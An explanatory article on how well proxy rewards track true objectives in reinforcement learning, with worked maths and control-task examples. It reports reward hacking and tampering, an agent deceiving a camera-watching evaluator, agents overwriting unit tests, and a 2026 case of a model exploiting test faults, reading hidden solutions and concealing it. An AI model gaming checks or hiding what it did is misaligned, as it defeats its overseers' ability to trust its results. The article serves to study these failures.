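# Informativeness and expressiveness: two measures of whether a proxy reward tracks the true objective

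## Why can an agent score well on its reward and still miss the goal?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Designers use this method when they can score behaviour but cannot specify the right action at every moment, as with walking robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, large language models. The score is meant to represent what the designers want, but it is often only a rough substitute, called a *proxy reward*. The score they would use if they could, called the *true objective* or *true reward*, remains unwritten or unmeasured.

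Informativeness and expressiveness are two measures of how well a proxy reward works. One is how closely the agent's behaviour after training approximates what the proxy rewards, and the other is how strongly the proxy's total reward correlates with the true objective. Neither name is standard, and "fit to the proxy" and "correlation with the goal" are easier to tell apart.

### A pole on a cart

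One small control task is enough to introduce the vocabulary. In the version on the *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, an open-source library of practice tasks, a pole stands hinged on a cart that runs along a frictionless track. The agent has to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, described here by four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The velocities matter because a pole leaning two degrees needs a different push if it is swinging back than if it is falling. An *action* is what the agent does in a state, here a fixed push to the left or to the right. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Push towards the side on which the pole leans" is a crude policy, since it uses only one of the four numbers. A policy may also be random, giving each action a probability.

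An *episode* is one run of the task. It begins with all four numbers at random values near zero and ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The agent gets a reward of +1 for every step, including the last, and the *episode return* is the total. An agent that drops the pole after 30 steps has a return of 30, and the maximum return is 500.

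Designers often give later rewards less weight, which is *discounting*. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the return $G$ is the sum of the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a perfect episode has a return of about 99 instead of 500. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Because the starting state is random, and the policy may be too, a fair comparison of two policies uses their expected return, the average of $G$ over the episodes each would produce.

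Gymnasium offers a second reward for the same task: 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step where the pole falls or the cart leaves its range. Both rewards are meant to keep the pole up. Without discounting, though, the second gives a return of −1 whether the pole falls at step 20 or step 499, so the learning algorithm gets no sign of progress until the agent survives a whole episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 20 gives a return of −0.83 and a fall at step 200 gives −0.14, so the algorithm can detect progress even when the agent doesn't survive the whole episode.

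### Why designers use a stand-in

In pole balancing, the reward nearly matches what the designer wants, but most goals are harder to put into a formula. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind essay on agents that satisfy the letter of an objective but miss its intent, points out that a designer can easily leave out one of the conditions that make up the desired outcome. The mistake can also lie in the training environment. In one of the essay's examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designer had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics.

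Other objectives are easy to state but hard to measure. In a traffic example from *Correlated Proxies*, a 2024 paper on reward hacking, the true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles. A simulator can compute this, but on real roads it would take a record of every trip. When the objective depends on human judgement, engineers commonly collect ratings from people, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. But raters can only judge what they see. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent with a grasping task that learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the human evaluator as if it had grasped the object.

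Sometimes an agent cannot learn from the true objective even when the designers can write it down and measure it. In 2016 Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola trained a simulated glider to climb on rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the height it had gained, which was their true objective, and penalized it heavily for touching the ground. The glider failed to learn, because a single reward after two and a half minutes of flight is weak evidence of which of 150 decisions helped. The reward that worked best was a proxy, a weighted sum of the vertical wind speed and its acceleration at every second, and within a few hundred episodes the glider was spiralling upwards. A proxy can therefore bring an agent closer to the goal than rewarding the goal directly would.

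### Two links that can fail

An agent can fail to do what its designers want for two reasons. First, the trained agent may not achieve what the proxy rewards. Training may have been too short, or the agent may never have tried the behaviour that is rewarded. A learning algorithm strengthens whatever happened to come before reward, but it does not guarantee that the final policy collects all the available reward. Second, the proxy may not reward what the designers want.

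Krakovna and colleagues make the same distinction between two kinds of work. *Algorithm design* means building agents that collect a high reward, whatever the reward is, and *reward design* means choosing a reward that captures the intended outcome. The distinction applies to their example of a robot that flipped a toy block it should have stacked, and to a boat in the video game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish a race quickly. To make learning easier, they added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the agent learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. This is a success for someone using the game to compare algorithms, since the agent found a rich source of reward without being shown it, but a failure for someone who wanted the boat to finish the race. A better algorithm would not have fixed that failure.

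Surprising behaviour doesn't show whether an agent has missed the goal. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, the move astonished experts much as the circling boat did. But it helped AlphaGo win, which was both what the program was rewarded for and what its designers wanted.

The links can also fail separately. An agent that drops the pole after 30 steps has failed to earn a high reward, however good the reward is. Suppose instead that the pole carries a camera and the designers want a steady picture. A policy that rocks the pole between 11 degrees left and 11 degrees right for 500 steps earns the full 500, but the picture is useless. Failure to earn a high reward may also hide a flaw in the reward. A weaker algorithm might never have found the circling trick, and its boat might have ended up nearer the finish line.

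A failure on the second link is usually called *reward hacking*, in which the agent raises the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward or fails to raise it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They count *reward tampering*, in which the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, as a special case. For instance, the agent might interfere with a sensor or with the memory that stores the signal. Krakovna and colleagues list tampering as a problem separate from reward design. The difference doesn't matter here, because in both cases the proxy reward rises without any benefit to the designers.

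### Putting a number on the second link

The common measure of how well two quantities move together is the Pearson correlation coefficient, $r$. Take a set of episodes and note two numbers for each, the proxy return $x_i$ and the true return $y_i$. The question is whether episodes that are above average on one are also above average on the other, and in proportion:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

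The bars denote averages over the set. In the numerator, an episode adds a positive amount when both returns are on the same side of their averages and a negative amount when they are on opposite sides. The denominator adjusts for how widely each return is spread, which keeps $r$ between −1 and 1. $r$ is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. If either return is the same in every episode, the denominator is zero and $r$ is undefined. This happens in a batch of perfect cart-pole episodes, which all have a return of 500.

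Skalse and colleagues use a toy example in which a robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The true reward for each room is 1. There are eight combinations, including cleaning nothing. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the correlation between the proxy return and the true return over those eight is 0.58. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the correlation rises to 0.82.

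Multiplying every proxy return by ten or adding 100 to each does not change $r$, so $r$ does not measure how much true return comes with an extra point of proxy return. The constant has to be added once per episode, however. Adding 1 to every *step* of the second cart-pole reward changes $r$, because the undiscounted return for a fall, which was −1 at any length, then grows with the length of the episode.

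The correlation $r$ can also understate or miss a curved relationship. Suppose four cart-pole episodes end in falls at steps 20, 100, 200 and 400. The undiscounted total of the first reward and the discounted return of the second ($\gamma = 0.99$) rank the episodes in the same order, but $r$ is 0.88 because equal differences in length do not give equal differences in discounted return. The correlation can even be zero when one quantity completely determines the other, as with pole angles of −10, 0 and 10 degrees and their distances from upright of 10, 0 and 10.

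A proxy with a high $r$ can still mislead an agent, because $r$ is an average over a set of episodes and a single bad option that the proxy overrates is enough for the agent to go wrong. In the cleaning example, the proxy with a correlation of 0.82 never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the true reward, though it does leave some of them tied. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the correlation rises to 0.91. But this proxy gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are truly worth 2.5 together, and only 1 point for cleaning the kitchen, which is worth 3. An agent that switches from the kitchen to the other two rooms therefore raises its score but lowers its true reward.

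### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law warns that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control outcomes. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy, but a later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The essay *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with school exams. Marks reflect students' understanding quite faithfully until students are pressed for good grades. Then they learn for the test or cheat, and their marks rise without their understanding improving. Training on a proxy reward applies the same pressure, since the algorithm searches for whatever raises the proxy. The law does not specify which correlations will break or how much training it takes to break them.

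### A case from 2026

In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, on a suite of software tasks. The suite has over 100 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the model exploited faults in the test software, accessed solutions it was not supposed to see, and then tried to hide what it had done.

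METR normally counts a run that breaks the rules as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of what the model can do. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, so the post is unlikely to be harsher on the company than the evidence required. In the model's system card, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

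METR's scoring program tests a finished model and is not the reward OpenAI used to train it. The case is therefore direct evidence that a capable agent can raise a score without doing the task, but only indirect evidence of a fault in the training reward. Such a fault is still plausible. Many recent gains in reasoning come from reinforcement learning on outcomes that a program can check, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* notes that this kind of training can also teach a model to look for a hidden answer key.

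How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the test. The same article gives results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11%, the lowest listed, and xAI's Grok had 78%. The security company Gray Swan ran a different set of 25 scenarios. For that test, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 4.1% for the same Claude model, 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

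## What do informativeness and expressiveness measure?

Informativeness and expressiveness are more useful than a cheating rate for judging whether training on a proxy reward brought an agent closer to the goal. A cheating rate measures only how often the agent's score diverges from its task. As a working definition, *informativeness* is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true objective over a stated set of episodes, and it can be computed before any agent has trained on the proxy. *Expressiveness* is how well the trained agent fits the proxy, measured here as the share of the attainable proxy return that the agent collects, and it can be computed without knowing the true objective.

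### Correlation with the goal

Let $P$ be the proxy return of an episode and $T$ its true return. Let $\pi_0$ be the *reference policy*, the one whose behaviour supplies the episodes on which the designers judge the proxy. The correlation with the goal is

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(P,T)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_T},$$

where $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_T$ are the standard deviations of the two returns. This is the Pearson coefficient $r$ again, with averages over all the episodes $\pi_0$ would produce instead of over a finite sample. It compares totals, not single steps. A reward of 1 per step and a lump sum at the end equal to the number of steps look very different from moment to moment, but their undiscounted returns have a correlation of 1.

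A reported correlation is incomplete without its policy, because another policy visits different states and may give a different value for the same two rewards. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) therefore reports two values for each model size. One comes from a copy of the agent saved in the first 1% of training, and the other from the copy with the highest proxy reward. Each value is calculated from only 30 episodes. If the returns are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73.

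Researchers can also pool episodes from many agents. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) used a fixed dataset of varied behaviour to measure how well objectives that do not refer to the task, such as information gain, correlate with the task reward. Pooling can produce a high correlation only because good agents score above bad ones on both measures. The proxy may still be useless for comparing two episodes by the same agent.

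### Fit to the proxy

Let $J_P(\pi)$ be the expected proxy return of a policy $\pi$. The fit is

$$F(\pi) = \frac{J_P(\pi) - J_P(\pi_{\text{rand}})}{J_P(\pi^{*}) - J_P(\pi_{\text{rand}})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{rand}}$ picks its actions at random and $\pi^{*}$ earns the highest proxy return attainable. A random policy has a fit of 0, the best policy has a fit of 1, and a policy that does worse than random has a negative fit. Suppose random pushes keep the cart-pole's pole up for 20 steps on average. An agent that averages 260 steps then has a fit of 240/480, or 0.5. Subtracting the random score matters more in tasks where any behaviour earns a lot. If random actions already earned 400 points out of 500, the raw share would credit them with 80%.

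Fit depends on the proxy as well as on the agent. For example, an agent that always drops the pole at step 499 has a fit of 0.998 under the reward of +1 per step, but a fit of 0 under the reward that gives only −1 for a fall, with no discounting, because it gets the same return as a random policy.

The weak point of the formula is $J_P(\pi^{*})$. In cart-pole the maximum is known to be 500, but in most tasks nobody knows the best attainable return, so designers have to substitute the best score reached so far. If an undiscovered loophole gives a higher return, every fit calculated so far is too high, and the agent that finds the loophole will have a fit above 1.

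There is another reading of "approximates", which concerns the agent's predictions instead of its behaviour. Many agents contain a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. One could measure how closely such an agent approximates the proxy by the average squared gap between the critic's estimate $\hat{G}$ and the return $G$ that follows:

$$E(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(\hat{G} - G)^2\big].$$

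The two readings can give opposite results. An agent that always drops the pole at step 20 and predicts a return of 20 makes no error, but its fit is 0. An agent that balances perfectly but predicts 600 every time has a fit of 1 and an error of 10,000. Better predictions can also lead to worse behaviour. If tampering with a sensor produces a high reward, a critic that predicts this is more accurate than one that doesn't, but it makes the agent more likely to tamper. The behavioural reading is more useful because designers care about what the agent does.

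### How the two combine

A regression connects the two measures to the change in the true return. Over the reference episodes, draw the straight line that best predicts $T$ from $P$ by least squares:

$$T = \alpha + \beta P + \varepsilon, \qquad \beta = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_P}.$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is the part of an episode's true return that the line misses. Over the reference episodes it averages zero and has no correlation with $P$, because least squares guarantees both. Now let a trained policy $\pi$ produce new episodes, and keep $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as they were. The equation still holds for every episode, since $\varepsilon$ is simply whatever is left over. Averaging it under $\pi$ and subtracting the average under $\pi_0$ removes $\alpha$ and leaves

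$$\Delta \bar{T} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_P}\,\Delta \bar{P} + \Delta \bar{\varepsilon}.$$

This is an identity, so it holds even if the relation between the two returns is curved.

If the reference policy is the random policy, the change in mean proxy return, $\Delta\bar{P}$, equals the fit times the gap between the best and the random proxy return. For any other reference policy, it equals that gap times the difference between the two policies' fits.

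The slope converts a change in the proxy into an expected change in the true objective. It equals the correlation, which has no units, multiplied by the ratio of the true objective's standard deviation to the proxy's. Suppose a traffic controller's proxy is average motorway speed and its true objective is the negative of total commute time. Over the reference episodes, speed has a standard deviation of 2 km/h, commute time has a standard deviation of 300 vehicle-minutes, and the correlation between the proxy and the true objective is 0.8. The slope is then 120 vehicle-minutes saved per km/h, so a controller that raises average speed by 5 km/h should save 600 vehicle-minutes.

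The mean residual, $\Delta\bar{\varepsilon}$, is the change in the true return that the line does not predict, and neither measure includes it. If the controller gets its 5 km/h by holding cars at the entrance ramps, the waiting might add 900 vehicle-minutes that the line doesn't account for, and total commute time would rise by 300. The designers would have had little warning, because the standard deviation of the residual over the reference episodes is $\sigma_T\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, here 180 vehicle-minutes. A residual of −900 is five standard deviations out, so they might never have seen an episode like the ones the trained controller produces every time.

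In the version of the cleaning robot example with a correlation of 0.91, the attic, bedroom and kitchen have true values of 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. If the reference policy picks one of the eight combinations of rooms at random, the slope is 1.83.

| Rooms the trained robot always cleans | Fit | Change in $P$ | Slope × change in $P$ | Change in residual | Change in $T$ |
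|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | −0.33 | −0.5 | −0.92 | +1.17 | +0.25 |
| Attic and bedroom | 0.33 | +0.5 | +0.92 | −1.17 | −0.25 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0.33 | +0.5 | +0.92 | +0.83 | +1.75 |
| All three | 1 | +1.5 | +2.75 | 0 | +2.75 |

The robot that cleans the attic and bedroom has the same fit as the one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen. They also have the same correlation, because they share a proxy and a reference policy. Yet one does worse than random on the true objective, while the other does much better. Any formula that uses only fit and correlation would therefore give the same result for both robots.

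### A case without a residual

For one kind of training, though, the residual drops out. In *success conditioning*, developers run the current policy, keep the episodes that succeeded and train the agent to imitate the actions in them. They do this with language models when they fine-tune a model on its own best answers. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what happens when the test for success is itself a proxy. In any one state,

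$$\frac{\text{true gain from conditioning on the proxy}}{\text{true gain from conditioning on true success}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{I}}{I}}\;\times\;\operatorname{Corr}(A,\tilde{A}).$$

The gain is the rise in the chance of true success if the agent changes its choice in this state and then acts as before. An action's advantage, $A$, is how much it raises the chance of true success above the state's average, and $\tilde{A}$ is the same quantity for proxy success. The correlation is computed across the actions the old policy would take. $I$, which Russo calls *action-influence*, measures how much the choice of action matters. It is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean of the success probability across actions, and $\tilde{I}$ is the same quantity for proxy success.

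The residual vanishes because of how the new policy forms. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an action is its old probability multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{chance of proxy success after that action}}{\text{average chance of proxy success in that state}}.$$

The weight on each action therefore increases linearly with its proxy advantage. If we regress $A$ on $\tilde{A}$ over the old policy's actions, the residual is uncorrelated with $\tilde{A}$, so shifting weight in proportion to $\tilde{A}$ leaves the residual's mean at zero. This works for one update in one state. The correlation may be different under the new policy.

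The formula also shows that an imperfect proxy can be a better training signal than the goal. Russo's example has 100 slot-machine arms. One pays 0.9 on average and varies little, while the other 99 pay 0.5 on average but often pay close to 0 or 1. The agent starts by pulling all the arms equally often, and the proxy counts a pull as a success if it pays more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the good arm succeeds in about 99% of pulls and a typical other arm in about 37%. This contrast is sharper than the one between their average payouts, and one round of conditioning on the proxy yields about twice the gain of conditioning on the payout. But with a threshold of 0.99, the good arm succeeds in only 1.5% of pulls and a typical other arm in about 6%, so training moves the agent away from the good arm.

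### Four combinations

Designers hope for a high fit with a high correlation, but the residual can still lead to a bad outcome. *Reward Function Design*, a guide to the subject, gives the example of a reward for writing code that passes its unit tests, where an agent can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. The correlation would be high because, among honest attempts, programs that pass the tests presumably also tend to work properly. An agent that replaced the tests would have a perfect fit even if its programs were worthless. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found reward hacking in agents whose proxy and true returns had a significant positive correlation.

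When the fit is high and the correlation is near zero, the proxy gain predicts no change in the true return, and any change comes from the residual. When the correlation is negative, the line predicts that a closer fit does more harm, but training on the proxy can still help. This is because the line describes the reference episodes and doesn't show what would happen if the agent raised $P$ on purpose. For example, a robot might be rewarded for each piece of rubbish it picks up, while the true objective is a clean floor at the end of the day. On days when the house starts out filthy, the robot picks up more and still leaves a dirtier floor, which makes the correlation negative. Training it to pick up more rubbish would still help, and in the identity this appears as a large positive residual that outweighs the negative slope.

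When the fit is low but the correlation is high, the training needs improvement, not the proxy. In Russo's example, an agent chooses between two arms that succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, and it starts by pulling each half the time. Conditioning on actual success makes the proxy identical to the goal, so the correlation is 1. Yet the success rate rises only from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain, or a fit of 0.01. The update is small because the two arms succeed almost equally often, so the successful pulls are split almost evenly between them.

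If both are low, designers can't learn much about the proxy from the trained agent, since it never pursued the proxy effectively. A low fit does not show that the agent's behaviour is close to random. The robot that always cleans the kitchen behaves consistently but has a fit of −0.33.

The two measures correspond only loosely to a distinction that alignment researchers often draw. *Reward Function Design* separates *outer misalignment*, where the reward function rewards behaviour the programmer did not want, from *inner misalignment* or *goal misgeneralization*, where the fault lies in what the agent has learned. Correlation concerns the reward and fit concerns the learner, but a high fit can hide inner misalignment. Suppose a maze-running agent has a reward for reaching the exit, and in every training maze the exit is in the top right corner. An agent that has learned only to go to the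 top right has a fit of 1 on those mazes. Measuring the fit reveals the mistake only if the test includes mazes with the exit elsewhere. Anyone reporting a fit therefore needs to state the conditions it was measured under, just as anyone reporting a correlation needs to state the policy.

### Capability and alignment in gradient descent

One proposal for analysing gradient descent uses a similar pair of measures, which it calls capability and alignment. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that reduces a loss $L$, such as the error in predicting the next word of a text. The adjustments stop when the gradient, the slope of the loss, reaches zero, and this can happen at a poor solution as well as at a good one. The proposal therefore takes the size of the gradient, $G$, to be what the algorithm really minimises, and the loss to be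 what its designers want it to minimise. Capability is the average change in a quantity over a long training run, so for the loss it is

$$C_L = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[L(t) - L(0)\big],$$

and $C_G$ has the same form. A more negative value means more improvement. Alignment is the ratio $a = C_L / C_G$, which gives $C_L = a\,C_G$. Take two runs that start with the same loss and the same size of gradient but settle at different solutions. Both bring the gradient to zero, so in the long run they are equally capable at reducing it, but the run that ends with the lower loss has the higher alignment.

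Here $C_G$ corresponds to the proxy gain and $a$ to the slope. The equation has no residual because $a$ is calculated after training, from the changes that actually took place, and so includes everything the regression would have missed. For the same reason, the equation can't predict anything. For the cleaning robot, the ratio of true gain to proxy gain is −0.5 if it cleans the attic and bedroom, and 3.5 if it cleans the bedroom and kitchen. The regression slope of 1.83 is available beforehand and is the same for both, but it is badly wrong for the first. The ratio also depends on units, so doubling every value of $G$ halves the alignment of the same training run.

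### Expressivity in the wider literature

Other authors use similar words for different things. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness Of Reward Functions In Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward informative when it speeds up the agent's learning. "Expressivity" usually refers to whether any reward can capture a given task, which is more about correlation with the goal than about fit.

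In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied which tasks a *Markov reward* can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

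One of their examples has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot passes two doors, each of which it can lock or leave open, and must lock at least one. Three plans are acceptable and should count as equally good: lock both, lock only the first, or lock only the second. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the extra reward for locking the first and the second door. The four plans, including the one that leaves both doors open, then have returns of $u_1+u_2$, $u_1$, $u_2$ and 0. For locking both to be worth the same as locking only the first, $u_2$ must be 0. By the same reasoning, $u_1$ must be 0. All four returns are then 0, so leaving both doors open is worth as much as the three acceptable plans.

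This limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose the four plans are equally likely, and the true return is 1 for each acceptable plan and 0 for the unacceptable one. The best Markov reward on these states rewards each door equally, and its correlation with the goal is $\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82. The imperfect correlation does no harm here, because an agent with a perfect fit locks both doors, which is acceptable. Abel and colleagues also define a looser standard, under which acceptable plans may differ in return as long as each beats every unacceptable one. The equal reward meets this standard.

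Suppose the task is instead to lock exactly one door. Locking both or neither now has a true return of 0, and the other two plans have a true return of 1. For any $u_1$ and $u_2$, the correlation over the four plans is zero or undefined, and no choice of these values ranks both acceptable plans above both unacceptable ones. Yet a reward of +1 for locking the first door and −1 for locking the second makes a well-trained robot lock only the first, which completes the task. A proxy with zero correlation can thus lead to a perfect outcome, because the agent needs only one good plan at the top of the ranking, while the correlation depends on all four.

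Designers can remove the limit by adding memory to the state. If the state records whether the robot locked the first door, the reward for locking the second can depend on it, and the proxy return can equal the true return in every episode for either task. For finite environments, Abel and colleagues provide polynomial-time algorithms that find a Markov reward for a task or establish that none exists.

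In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. *Reward machines*, one of the 17, have the kind of memory that the door tasks require. Another, *linear temporal logic*, states an objective as a formula about the whole episode, such as "the robot eventually locks a door", which is either true or false. It captures the first door task exactly, but when nothing is left to chance, every fixed plan scores 0 or 1. It therefore cannot put three such plans in strict order, which the cleaning robot's designers would need to do for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Subramani and colleagues argue that none of the 17 is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

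## How do the two measures come out in familiar control tasks?

With only four plans for two doors, or eight combinations of rooms, we can list every behaviour and calculate both measures exactly. A control task has far too many behaviours to list, so the correlation depends on which episodes the designers sample, and the fit depends on the training algorithm.

### Cart-pole

The true objective in cart-pole is to keep the pole up for as long as possible, and Gymnasium's default reward of +1 per step measures exactly that. If every episode ends in a fall and the falls happen at different times, the reward's correlation with the true objective is 1.

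The proxy return stops matching how long an agent can balance the pole once an episode reaches the time limit. Suppose four agents would drop the pole after 100, 300, 600 and 5,000 steps without a time limit. With a limit of 500 steps, their proxy returns are 100, 300, 500 and 500, and the correlation between these returns and the uncapped times is only 0.59. The limit also affects the fit. An agent that always drops the pole at step 250 has a perfect fit in an older version of the task, which stops after 200 steps. In the 500-step version, its fit is 0.48 if random pushes keep the pole up for 20 steps.

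A high fit is easy to reach in this task. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) showed this without any training in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. They filled 10,000 small neural networks with random weights and ran each for 20 episodes of the 200-step version. With the simplest network design, over 3% of the networks averaged more than 195 steps, the usual mark for solving the task, so random guessing would take about 33 attempts on average to find one. The mean scores also rise smoothly from the worst network to the best, so a learning algorithm can improve a policy in small steps.

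Gymnasium's alternative reward of −1 for a fall gives every failed episode the same undiscounted return, so the correlation is undefined for an agent that always falls.

### Mountain car

In mountain car, the designers want a car with a weak engine to reach a flag on top of a hill as quickly as possible. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page documents the rules of Gymnasium's version. The car starts at rest at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4, and the flag is to the right, at 0.5. At each step the agent accelerates left, accelerates right or does neither, and it gets a reward of −1. The episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps.

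The engine changes the car's velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025, depending on the slope. A car that starts at the lowest point, about −0.52, and always accelerates right rolls back after reaching about −0.24. To reach the flag, the agent has to drive away from it first, up the opposite slope, and rock back and forth until the car has enough momentum.

The proxy matches the goal almost perfectly. A car that arrives after 120 steps has a return of −120, and one that arrives after 150 steps has a return of −150. Over successful episodes with different arrival times, the correlation between the proxy and true returns is 1. But an untrained agent almost never arrives, so its return is −200 every time and the correlation is undefined. A correlation of zero would be evidence against the proxy, because it would mean that both returns varied without a linear trend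 between them, but an undefined correlation isn't evidence either way.

An untrained agent rarely succeeds. When Oller and colleagues' random networks included bias terms (constant offsets added to each neuron's input), at least 99.9% of them missed the flag in all 20 episodes. Networks without bias terms did somewhat better, and the best of them averaged −120.2. *Generative Adversarial Imagination for Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts the time a policy that picks its actions at random needs to reach the goal at over 5,000 steps, more than 25 times the limit.

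The correlation is therefore undefined because of the time limit, which *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls aggressive. Early implementations of mountain car had no limit, and agents took a few thousand steps on average to finish their first episode. In a modified version of the task used in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025), the expected time to reach the goal fell from about 10,000 steps to about 100 during training. Without a limit, even an untrained agent finishes some episodes sooner than others, and the correlation is 1 from the start.

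### What different learners make of the same reward

The fit is easier to calculate than the correlation here, because both ends of the scale can be estimated. A random policy scores practically −200. For the upper end, *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2023) divides position and velocity into 1,000 intervals each and computes a nearly optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it. That policy's average return serves as the upper bound. A cruder choice is −110, the score that Oller and colleagues took from public leader boards as the threshold for solving the task. With that upper bound, their best random network has a fit of 0.89 without any training.

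The fit also varies greatly with the learning algorithm. *DQN with model-based exploration* (2019) compared several algorithms over 400 training episodes. Monte Carlo policy gradient, which adjusts a policy according to the returns of whole episodes, learned nothing in any run. If every return is −200, the algorithm has no better episodes to reinforce. A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and updates the estimates step by step, began to improve after at least 100 episodes, but failed completely in one run. The source of the data also matters. In *Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets* (2025), policies trained on records of random driving never reached the top of the hill.

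A DQN can learn from failed episodes because it receives a reward of −1 at every step. If its estimates start near zero, each −1 lowers the estimate for the action just taken. Untried actions then have the highest estimates, so the agent tries them next.

In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) compared this reward with one that gives +1 at the flag and 0 everywhere else. They extended the valley to the left to make the flag harder to find, and they sometimes moved the car back to its starting point during training. With the +1 reward, a moderate rate of resets sped up learning because the car reached the flag more often. With −1 per step, finding the flag was no longer the main obstacle, so resets made little difference, and the most frequent ones slowed learning a little. But over episodes of equal length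 that all miss the flag, each reward gives a constant return. The correlation is therefore undefined for both and cannot be used to tell which is easier to learn from.

### Paying the car for height or speed

A designer who sees the agent fail might replace the −1 reward with one that changes more often, such as the car's height. The correlation would still be undefined for an untrained agent, because its true return is always −200 even though the car's height varies from episode to episode.

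Suppose the height runs from 0 on the valley floor to 1 at the crest, and the agent gets its current height as reward at every step. A partly trained agent reaches the flag in some episodes and not in others. If its average height is the same in every episode, longer episodes collect more reward, and the correlation with arriving early is −1. The correlation can also be positive. It is 0.38 if three episodes reach the flag after 120, 140 and 160 steps with an average height of 0.4, and a fourth fails with an average height of 0.2.

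Full training on this proxy leads to a worse result than one would expect from either number. The reward stops when the car reaches the flag and the episode ends, so a policy that maximizes the proxy never finishes. From about position 0.39 onwards, the slope is gentle enough for the engine to hold the car in place. An agent that gets to 0.45 after 120 steps and waits there until time runs out collects about 79 more points than one that drives on to the flag.

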